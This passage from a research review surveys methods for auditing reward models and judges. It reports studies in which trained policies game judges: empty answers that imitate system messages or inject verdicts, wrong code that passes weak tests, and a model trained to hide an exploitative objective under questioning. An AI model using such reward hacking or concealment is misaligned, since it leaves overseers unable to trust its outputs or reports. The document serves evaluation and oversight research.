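*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) applied this kind of regression to two small open reward models from OpenAssistant. Only the later model's training data included Anthropic's public set of 160,800 answer pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4-turbo labelled whether each answer had each of 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the target features, which the training was supposed to reward. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn to favour by accident.

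The regression is

r(xᵢ, y) = αᵢ + Σ βₖ fₖ(y) + ε,

where fₖ(y) is 1 if the answer has feature k and 0 if it doesn't, and αᵢ is a separate constant for each prompt. Revel and colleagues call βₖ the *feature imprint*. The constant absorbs whatever the two answers to a prompt have in common, such as the difficulty of the question. With two answers per prompt, the regression in effect compares the difference in scores with the difference in labels, so a pair reveals nothing about a feature that both answers have. GPT-4-turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs, which leaves about a quarter of the data to estimate those two effects.

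The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, whose scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. If these estimates are right, the extra training led the reward model to favor harmless answers and reduced, but did not eliminate, its bonus for eloquent ones.

But the regression controls only for the features that GPT-4-turbo labelled. Suppose eloquent answers also contain fewer factual mistakes, and none of the labels captures accuracy. The regression would then attribute some of the effect of accuracy to eloquence. The prompt constants couldn't prevent this, because the two answers to a prompt differ in accuracy. GPT-4-turbo might also call an answer eloquent partly because it is good in other ways.

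The labels and the scores may even share errors. Excluding ties, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but in only 34% of the pairs that both ranked wrongly. Revel and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-turbo and the later reward model interpret helpfulness and harmlessness in a similar way, which sometimes differs from the human labels. But if both mistake length for helpfulness, the regression will show a large imprint for helpfulness even though the reward model is responding to length.

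The researchers also had a language model change the tone of the answers in 1% of the pairs. The later reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive an answer sounded were significantly linked to new disagreements, raising their odds by 12% or 13%. Changes in eloquence were not, as we'd expect if part of the eloquence imprint came from something else. But the sample had only about 1,600 pairs before exclusions, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

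### Features that cannot matter

Revel and colleagues did not test their regression on features that cannot affect the score, so the examples below are illustrations, not published results.

A reward model should not score an answer of 1,204 characters higher than one of 1,205. The auditor can label each answer by whether its character count is even, add that label to the regression and check whether its coefficient is significant. One such test provides little evidence, but the auditor can create many more labels with a hash function, which turns a text into a number that looks random. Changing the function's starting value gives every answer a new number, which the auditor labels as even or odd. If the standard errors are right, about 50 of 1,000 such labels should have coefficients that are significant at the 5% level, and a count from 37 to 63 would be normal.

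This test can catch an easy mistake with prompt constants. An auditor might remove the constants by subtracting each pair's average from its scores and labels, then run an ordinary regression on the results. The software won't adjust for the thousands of averages already estimated, so its standard errors will be too small by a factor of √2, and about 17% of the arbitrary labels will look significant.

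Like the random labels in the earlier audit of numbered lists, these labels can't reveal confounding, because they are unrelated to an answer's accuracy, tone or topic.

### Borrowing a feature from another answer

If the audit compares answers to different questions, the auditor can adapt the earlier test that used the score of a second answer to the same prompt. They use the second answer's label, which records whether that answer has a list, instead of its score. That label can't affect the first answer's score, but it depends on the same topic and difficulty.

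Suppose an auditor has two answers to each prompt, and half the prompts are how-to questions. Lists appear in 80% of the answers to how-to questions and 20% of the rest. Within each type of question, whether one answer has a list is unrelated to whether the other does. The auditor leaves out the prompt constants and regresses each answer's score on two labels, one for a list in the answer itself and one for a list in the other answer. In a very large sample, the coefficients would be:

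| What really affects the score | List in the answer itself | List in the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| How-to questions score 1 point higher | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Lists add 0.5 points | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.44 |

In the first row, lists have no effect, but the regression gives them a coefficient of 0.44. The borrowed label exposes the problem because its coefficient should be zero but is just as large.

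The regression also has to include the answer's own label. When one answer to a question contains a list, the other often does too, so if the auditor used only the borrowed label, its coefficient in the second row would be 0.18 even without confounding. This follows Eggers and colleagues' advice to hold the real treatment constant when testing a placebo treatment.

In the third row, subtracting the borrowed coefficient from the real one gives the true effect of 0.5. Prompt constants would give the same answer more directly. The borrowed label is therefore most useful when the auditor has adjusted for topic or difficulty another way and wants to check whether the adjustment was enough.

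The test is useless for a regression like the one in *SEAL*, which has two answers per prompt and already includes a constant for each prompt. Replacing each answer's harmlessness label with its partner's reverses the sign of the label difference in every pair, so the imprint of 2.09 becomes exactly −2.09. The swap guarantees this result, even though it would look like a dramatic failure.

Confounding between two answers to the same prompt could bias *SEAL*'s estimates. A better placebo would be a fact about the answer that the reward model never receives, such as which of two chatbots wrote it. If the labelled features capture everything about the text that affects the score, the chatbot's identity should add nothing to the regression. A large coefficient would show that the labels miss something that affects the score, and the imprints of other features might include part of its effect.

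### An empirical p-value

Estimates from arbitrary labels can also replace the usual standard error. Suppose an audit estimates that lists add 0.30 to the score, with a standard error of 0.10 and a p-value of about 0.003. The auditor suspects the standard error is too small because lists are concentrated in certain topics. So they create 999 arbitrary labels that are concentrated by topic in the same way, and run the regression with each label in place of lists.

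Suppose the arbitrary estimates have a standard deviation of 0.20, twice the reported standard error, and 133 of the 999 have an absolute value of at least 0.30. The formula in *Reward Auditor* then gives an empirical p-value of (133 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.134, so the evidence that lists have an effect is weak. With the original standard errors, about a third of the arbitrary labels would have looked significant. Fowler and Hall use elections without shark attacks for the same kind of calibration.

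The arbitrary labels also have to be as common as the real feature. About half of all answers have an even character count. In the same data, estimates for a feature that appears in only 5% of answers would vary about 2.3 times as much as estimates for even character counts, so comparing the two would make an ordinary fluctuation in the rare feature's estimate look like a bias.

Labels borrowed from other answers don't give a valid p-value in this way. With ten answers to each question, the auditor could borrow from a different one each time, but the estimates would center on the amount of confounding instead of zero. They would also vary too little, because every repetition uses the same questions.

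### Planting a bias of known size

An audit that never finds anything would pass all these tests. The auditor therefore also needs a positive control, a case in which the evaluator has a known bias.

The simplest way to make one is to add a bonus to the evaluator's output:

new score = r(x, y) + b if the answer has the feature, and r(x, y) otherwise.

The auditor can then repeat the audit with different values of b and record how often it detects the bias. The result is a *detection curve*. For the hypothetical audit of bold type with 400 pairs and a standard error of 0.05, and assuming that bold has no effect of its own, the curve would be:

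| Planted bonus | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 52% |
| 0.15 | 85% |
| 0.20 | 98% |

If this audit finds nothing, a bias of 0.20 is unlikely but one of 0.05 is still quite possible.

Unlike a fixed bonus, a bias that a model learns from data may be strong for some questions and absent for others. Researchers can make a more realistic control by planting a spurious correlation in the training data, but then they no longer know exactly how large the resulting bias will be.

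In a Scale AI study, *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted nine patterns in training data. In one, correct answers contained an irrelevant date and wrong answers did not. Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They trained Llama models of three sizes with three training methods, producing 162 models in total.

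Accuracy often fell when the pattern became more common, but in several cases it stayed about the same or rose. Preference-based training methods did better in mathematics, while ordinary fine-tuning did better on most questions about documents.

Shuieh and colleagues measured accuracy on the task, not how strongly each model relied on the pattern. If accuracy didn't fall, a model might have ignored the dates or learned to insert them while still answering correctly. The share of affected training examples is therefore a poor measure of the size of the bias, and two strengths are too few to draw a detection curve. The study also tested models that write answers, not evaluators.

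Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted biases in reward models at several strengths. They removed all examples with the formatting under test from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had a list or bold type and the rejected answer was the same text without that formatting. They trained a reward model on each mixture and measured how often it scored the formatted version higher in 200 test pairs.

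The table adds a calculation of how often an audit with only 50 pairs would find a win rate significantly different from 50%, assuming the true win rates equal the measured ones.

| Planted share of training data | List win rate | Detected with 50 pairs | Bold win rate | Detected with 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 5% | 57.5% | 18% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 88% | 61.0% | 34% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 95% | 66.0% | 63% |
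| 0.70% | 77.5% | 99% | 88.0% | Over 99% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | Over 99% | Not reported | – |

The smallest amount of biased training data, roughly 100 pairs, raised the win rate for lists by 20.5 points but the win rate for bold by only 3.5. The amount of biased data is therefore a poor guide to how easy the bias is to find. It makes more sense to plot detection against the bias the model learned, measured on a much larger set of pairs than the audit uses.

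The bold column also shows that a model without a planted bias may not be free of bias. Zhang and colleagues had deleted every training example with bold type, yet the reward model still chose the bold version in 57.5% of pairs. This is only just statistically significant with 200 pairs. If the preference is real, an auditor who reported it would be right, and counting that report as a false alarm would understate the audit's accuracy.

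The planted pairs may also be unusually easy to detect because the researchers made the training and test pairs in the same way, by removing formatting from existing answers. The reward model could have learned to dislike traces of the removal, such as an awkward line break where a list had been. Testing with pairs made by adding a list to ordinary prose would help rule this out.

### An auditing game with 52 invented errors

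In all these experiments, the auditor knows which feature to test. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, human auditors had to find the planted behaviours themselves. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained a language model on made-up documents that presented these errors as real research findings. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and held out the other five.

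The finished model also exploited the five held-out errors and new ones described in a prompt. It had apparently learned a general tendency to produce whatever reward models supposedly favour, not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this tendency when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model itself and its training data, and all three found the cause. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and after more than 70 hours of combined work it had found less than 15% of the behaviours and not the cause.

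The three successful teams all found the made-up documents, which were 0.01% of the pretraining data they received. The documents described the errors, which made them easy to list. The game is therefore better evidence that auditors can search training data than that they can detect arbitrary biases from behaviour. A real reward model may well favour chocolate, but its training data are unlikely to include an article describing that preference.

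Marks and colleagues also audited a language model, not an evaluator. An evaluator is in some ways easier to audit, because the auditor doesn't need it to answer questions about itself and can have it score any recipe with and without chocolate. The hard part is thinking to test for chocolate in the first place. To measure how often auditors find such a bias in an evaluator, researchers would need several reward models with different planted biases, some with none, and auditors who don't know which is which.

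*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its data. This model also exploited five held-out errors. After it was trained to resist questioning, it almost never revealed its objective, even when an automated interrogator already had that information. Two prompting techniques that had sometimes worked on the original model also failed.

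In the replication, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can inspect. They found one feature that was active when the model exploited several different errors, for example by recommending films or giving numbers unnecessary decimal places. In the original Llama model, it also responded to chemistry and other technical topics, so an auditor might not have recognised what it meant. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a game with human teams, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

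### Searching for unknown biases

Language models can suggest features that a human auditor wouldn't think of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) gave a language model several answers to the same prompt along with their scores, and asked which features distinguished the high-scoring answers. Other language models then rewrote answers to add each suggested feature. A feature counted as a bias if adding it raised the reward model's average score but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, usually preferred the version without it. The search kept the most promising features, generated variations of them and tested again.

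They applied this search to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in *Reward Auditor*. One of the sampled answers to questions about politics happened to contain a typing error, so the search first tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the score by 0.40 on average. Repeated words lowered it by 0.76, while extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91. The search ended with triple spaces, a feature few people would have thought to test, which raised the score by 0.41.

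Another search suggested that the reward model favoured unsupported quotations in answers about events that never happened. The researchers then tested invented details more broadly. Adding them raised the reward model's score by 2.52 on average, equivalent to a 93% win rate under the Bradley-Terry model, but the judge preferred the answers with invented details only 15.6% of the time.

This kind of search produces false positives because it keeps the candidates that did best on the same data used to test them. Each full search tested 320 candidates. If none had an effect and their estimates were independent, the best estimate would still average about 2.9 standard errors above zero, a result that would have a p-value of about 0.002 if the auditor had tested only that feature. On new data, that feature's estimate would average zero. Even a real bias will usually look smaller on new data,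 because the search is more likely to select candidates whose estimates were inflated by chance.

Wang and colleagues therefore used three separate sets of prompts. They searched for candidate features on the first set, retested those that passed on the second with a strict correction for multiple testing, and checked by hand for duplicates and harmless features. That left 17 candidates. On the third set, only 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

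The other seven biases may also have been real. If all 17 were real, and the tests of the reward model and the judge were independent with 80% power each, only about 11 would pass both on average. Some candidates were also debatable as biases, such as advising people distressed by a conspiracy theory to speak to a mental health professional, which many readers would consider good advice. New data can show that a reward model favours such advice, but not that it is wrong to do so.

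The researchers also used planted bonuses to check what their search might miss. They added a bonus for features such as lists or an opening "Sure", along with random noise, and ran the first step of the search ten times for each setting. This step often suggested the right feature even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the feature. Regression audits have the same limitation, since they can't estimate the effect of triple spaces if no answer contains them.

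In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models, called explainers, to explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. To check an explanation, they added the supposed cause to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passed if the lower score rose and the higher one fell. After training on the results of these checks, the explainers produced explanations that passed 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the models involved, so most still failed.

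Some explanations may have passed by luck. If a rewrite's side effects were equally likely to raise or lower each score, independently, a quarter of useless explanations would pass both checks. The true rate may be lower, since explanations from an older method passed only 19% to 23% of the time. He and colleagues could measure the true rate by running the same checks on explanations taken from unrelated pairs of answers.

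Other searches look for individual mistakes. The method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model's own scores to guide a search for answers it misjudges. One such answer proves that the reward model can make a mistake. But to claim that it generally favours invented quotations, for example, an auditor would have to show the same preference on prompts not used in the search.

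Retesting on new prompts protects against chance findings but not against faulty rewriting. If a language model makes an answer more detailed whenever it inserts an invented quotation, it will do the same on new prompts, and the false result will replicate. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by using rewriting models from three companies, although all three could make the same unintended change. An auditor testing triple spaces can avoid the problem by inserting them with a simple program. Invented quotations are harder to insert this way, and a convincing retest would probably need people to write them.

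## What happens when a model is trained against the evaluator

An auditor may find that a reward model favours triple spaces, and confirm this on new prompts, without knowing whether a policy trained against that reward model would learn to write them. If the policy never writes any, the reward model can't reward them. Conversely, an evaluator can pass every test, and the policy trained against it can then produce something nobody thought to test.

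An audit and a training run use different answers. The *audit distribution* contains the prompts and answers that someone uses to test the evaluator. The *policy distribution* contains the answers that a model produces after training against that evaluator. Suppose a judge always accepts a certain empty reply, and that reply makes up 1 in 10,000 of the answers in an audit. The flaw lowers the judge's accuracy in the audit by only 0.01 percentage points, but a model that learns to use the reply could give it to every question.

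### Predicting which flaw a policy exploits first

A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu and colleagues combine these two conditions in a number they call *exposure*:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's false-acceptance rate for it.

The share is measured in the starting model, before any training against the judge. The experiments used 256 responses per step. If the starting model produces one pattern in 2% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the policy receives about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. If it produces another pattern in 0.5% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the policy receives about 1.2. Exposure therefore predicts that the policy will exploit the first pattern sooner, although an auditor who looked only at the judge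 would worry more about the second.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers each prompt several times and the answers that score above the group's average are reinforced. They checked its output for the 14 kinds of empty answer they had tested on the judges. Some consist only of a punctuation mark, random characters, the word "True", a repeated phrase or an opening with no solution after it. Others present a verdict in LaTeX, in HTML, in lookalike letters or in another language. The rest imitate a system message, give the judge instructions, plant a verdict, claim authority or assert that a proof exists.

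Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 responses matched any of these patterns, so even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given about one undeserved reward every 36 steps. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with empty ones. They made three versions of the model, in which each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% and 4% of the examples respectively, so that its frequency varied independently of how often the judges accepted it.

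The 36 main runs used the seven judges from those tests. The researchers trained all three versions with four of the judges on both hard and easy problems, and with the other three on hard problems only. The remaining three runs were controls that used a model with no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row.

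Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The table compares exposure with each of its two parts. For the 24 runs with the first four judges, the last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher value than a randomly chosen unexploited one.

| Measure | Highest for the first pattern exploited | Exploited pattern ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 97.4% |
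| False-acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 93.7% |
| Frequency in the starting model alone | 2 of 12 | 84.7% |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern the model exploited had neither the highest false-acceptance rate nor the highest frequency. But the last column shows that testing the judge alone already predicted fairly well which patterns were dangerous. Exposure mainly improved predictions of which pattern the model would exploit first.

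Exposure also predicted when exploitation would start. A pattern usually took off after the policy had collected a few hundred rewards for it (234 to 804 in the main runs), so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. By the fitted formula, the pattern with an exposure of 3.1 rewards per step would take off at about step 90. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off within the 300 steps of any main run.

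The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the model. Six later runs with new starting models provide better evidence. In each, the researchers planted two patterns in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the patterns so that exposure predicted the model would exploit one, while either frequency or the false-acceptance rate predicted it would exploit the other. They recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs, and exploitation always began within the predicted window, though always before its midpoint.

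### Hard prompts and later takeovers

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO explains much of this. If a judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a prompt, each accepted answer gets a training signal of

√[7(1 − q) / (8q)].

The training signal for an accepted answer is about 2.5 when the judge accepts one answer in eight, and about 0.5 when it accepts six. An empty answer that fools the judge is therefore reinforced much more strongly when the policy can rarely earn a reward honestly.

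For training to reinforce an empty answer, the judge must also accept it more often than the policy's usual answers. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and almost two-thirds of responses to easy ones. A pattern with a false-acceptance rate of 60% therefore beats the average on hard problems but falls slightly below it on easy ones, where training would discourage it. A version of exposure that accounts for this separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better (99.3%), but this was a secondary analysis. The comparison between hard and easy problems is also imperfect because they came partly from different sources.

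Exposure doesn't predict which pattern a run will end up with. In six runs, a second pattern spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once most responses in a group use the same pattern, that pattern earns only an average score for the group, so one with a higher acceptance rate can overtake it if the policy still occasionally produces the alternative.

This also limits the value of fixing one flaw at a time. The researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Blocking the pattern with the highest false-acceptance rate did not change which pattern the policy exploited. When they instead blocked the pattern it had exploited, the policy switched to a different one, and exploitation started only 10 or 20 steps later.

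### When a pass gives protection

One judge, xVerify, was not exploited in any of its six runs. It almost never accepted an empty reply. Even if all 256 responses in a step were the empty reply it accepted most often, the policy would receive only about one reward, which would do little to reinforce that reply.

A judge's general accuracy did not protect it from exploitation. On hard problems, policies exploited the judge fine-tuned to verify answers in all three training runs, and the less accurate original judge in one of three.

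Passing the test shows only that an evaluator resists the patterns the test includes. A larger policy, or a longer run, might produce empty answers outside the 14 families tested. The control runs, which were not seeded with empty answers, showed no exploitation, but they lasted only 300 steps and used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training run that led Zhao and colleagues to study empty answers collapsed even though no one had planted any.

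An auditor can still estimate exposure with little compute by sampling the model before training. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its true frequency is probably below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to 0.19 at this batch size, even for a judge that always accepts it. The calculation is less useful for a bias such as a bonus for length, because every answer has a length and the policy doesn't have to discover a pattern before training can start to exploit the bias.

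### A length penalty with side effects

Developers who find a length bias often correct the reward and then check that the bias has gone. Lamparth and colleagues tested what such a correction does to the policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, using the reward

new reward = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

where a token is a word or part of a word and λ sets the size of the penalty. They ran each of three values of λ four times.

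| Result after training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated in trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. But on open questions the model became less accurate and slightly more confident, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, meaning that the model stops exploiting one spurious feature and starts exploiting another.

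Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence close to their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy. The researchers argue that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to favour confident answers. That would account for the higher confidence, but accuracy may have fallen simply because the penalty was strong enough to make the policy drop useful content. At λ = 8, cutting 30 tokens raises the reward by 2.4, which under the Bradley-Terry model is the lead of an answer that wins 92% of comparisons. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for final accuracy is 29% to 52%, and the drop at λ = 4 could be due to chance.

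The result is a problem for a developer under either explanation, because a length check and a multiple-choice test would both have suggested that the correction had worked.

### Why an audit can't tell a removed bias from a relocated one

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated only on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the audit.

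Their proof uses a simple case in which the features of answers follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Say that the reward gives length a weight of w, and the correction sets that weight to zero. After training to the ideal solution,

change in average confidence = −(w/β) × Cov(length, confidence),

where β is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and Cov is the covariance of the two features in the *starting model's* answers. The reason is that a bonus for length also encourages whatever tends to accompany length. If the starting model's short answers are usually its more confident ones, the bonus was holding confidence down, and removing it lets confidence rise. The same formula gives the change in true quality if quality takes the place of confidence.

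With w/β equal to 1, four starting models could give these results:

| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | The correction works |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | Quality improves, but the policy also becomes more confident |
| −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 | Confidence replaces length, and quality falls |
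| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | The correction removes something useful |

The audit answers are the same in all four rows, and so are each answer's original reward, corrected reward and true quality. Any score based on them is therefore the same too. The audit lacks information about the starting model, and adding more features or test pairs doesn't supply it.

Covariances like these exist in real models. Among 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore make a policy more flattering. In the training experiment, however, the model didn't become significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

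The theorem shows that failures are possible but not how common they are, and an audit can be a useful guide without being conclusive. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 study of ten reward models by Wen and others, in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the results of training. The proof also requires the audit answers to come from a source other than the starting model. In the simple case above, an auditor who sampled answers from that model could measure the covariances directly. Real training is harder to predict because the relationships between features can change as the policy moves away from its starting point.

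### The evidence that would settle it

Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring the change in true quality and the change in each of the other spurious features is enough to tell the outcomes apart. To measure these changes, the developer trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compares their answers. A short training run or best-of-N selection can replace full training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more starting models from different families.

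They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but training behaves as if β had doubled. The lead of 0.1 that multiplied an answer's odds by 148 in the ideal solution would then multiply them by 12.

Developers use reward models because they can't measure true quality directly. A judge that shares the reward model's preferences would rate the policy too highly. Even a complete set of measurements covers only the features someone chose to track.

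A survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases found that none reported all the evidence needed to show success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 showed that the policy had improved but didn't report what happened to other spurious features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's quality. The missing evidence doesn't show that these corrections failed, and many may work well.

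The researchers ran their own checks on two of the methods. The first, a length calibration, subtracts the overall trend of scores with length. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. That figure pools answers to different prompts, while training and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one. For one reward model, best-of-N accuracy on arithmetic problems fell by 3.6 points. The second method, from Fein and colleagues, improved the selected answers for four of five reward models.

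### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

A policy can also earn many undeserved rewards from an evaluator's errors with little measurable harm. In programming tasks, software tests often replace a judge, and a weak set of tests accepts some wrong programs. The preregistered study *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks. One version earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

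Before training, the study sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and measured the share of those passing the original tests that failed the larger set. This audit predicted which tasks would give more undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks where the audit had found a weakness, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others. Some of the failing programs were correct, because the larger set has faulty tests too. A full review found that about 48% of them were definitely wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%.

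The policy trained on the weak tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training than the other policy, but scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks. The upper limit for that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin the study had set in advance, so the result is positive evidence that the harm was small. For Llama-3.2-1B, one of two other models, the estimate on new tasks from the same benchmark was too uncertain to meet that margin.

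The share of undeserved rewards also barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with the two other models showed no increase either, although for Llama the test could easily have missed an increase of four percentage points. The untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong programs. Training therefore seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the policy to make them more often.

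This is very different from the empty answers, which could take over a run within 100 steps. A likely reason is that an empty answer works on almost any problem, so every reward for it strengthens the same habit, whereas a wrong program that passes three weak tests works only on that task. The wrong program also looks like an honest attempt, and when a correct program appears in the same group, both get the same reward. An auditor who finds a flaw should check whether one behaviour could exploit it on many prompts. A reward model's bonus for length or invented details is more like the empty-answer flaw, because the same behaviour can earn it on many prompts.

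The study covers only small models and short tasks, and its finding of little harm may not hold for longer programs. On the kind of task the audit had flagged, the first model improved 1.6 points less with the weak tests, but the second model improved more with them.

### Random rewards as a placebo

A developer may also want to claim that a reward improved a model. The usual evidence is a higher benchmark score after training, but the score might have risen with any reward. Training on random rewards is a placebo test for this. The developer repeats the run with the same model, prompts and number of steps, but decides each reward by a coin flip. A coin flip carries no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from something else.

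In 2025, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with either correct or random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that correct rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The random rewards contained no information about correctness, yet the gain was almost three-quarters as large. With random rewards, models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and Qwen gained much less on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

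The original researchers suggested that the training algorithm, GRPO, was the cause. GRPO clips, or limits, how much one update can change the probability of a response. With random rewards, this clipping can reinforce what the model already does often. Qwen often reasons by writing code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, which is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

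A third paper, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), disputes both explanations. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and that stronger models are more likely to benefit from random rewards. In its experiments, a stronger Llama model improved, while Qwen-Math, which may have seen the benchmark, did not improve as much. This suggests that memorisation is not enough to produce the gain. Memorisation may still have contributed, because the paper reports signs of contamination in the models from which the stronger Llama was made.

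The choice of training prompts matters too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math improved with random rewards when trained on mathematics problems, but when trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, it improved little on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

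The placebo test doesn't require knowing the cause. Given the 21.4 points, a large gain on this benchmark with this model is weak evidence that the reward was any good. Correct rewards may still be useful, and the results on the new arithmetic problems suggest that they are. The remaining 7.7 points are not a reliable estimate of what correct rewards add, because both kinds of training may bring out the same abilities. In that case, correct rewards might have produced much of the 21.4 points by themselves. *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?* (Gao, 2026) proposes a further control that rewards whichever answer the model gives most often.

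A fair coin can also be a poor match for the real reward. Suppose a policy solves 5% of its problems and gives a group of eight answers to each one. In about 66% of groups, every answer is wrong, so the rewards are all equal and GRPO gets no training signal from them. With a fair coin, that happens in fewer than 1% of groups, so the placebo run changes the model far more often than the real one. A closer placebo would shuffle the real rewards among the eight answers in each group, which would keep the number of rewards the same and remove only their connection to the answers.

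Developers can also use this control for reward models and judges. If a policy improves as much when trained on a judge's shuffled verdicts as on its real ones, the improvement is not evidence that the judge can recognise a good answer. Developers should also measure the improvement on problems written after the model's training data cutoff and repeat the comparison with a model from another family.
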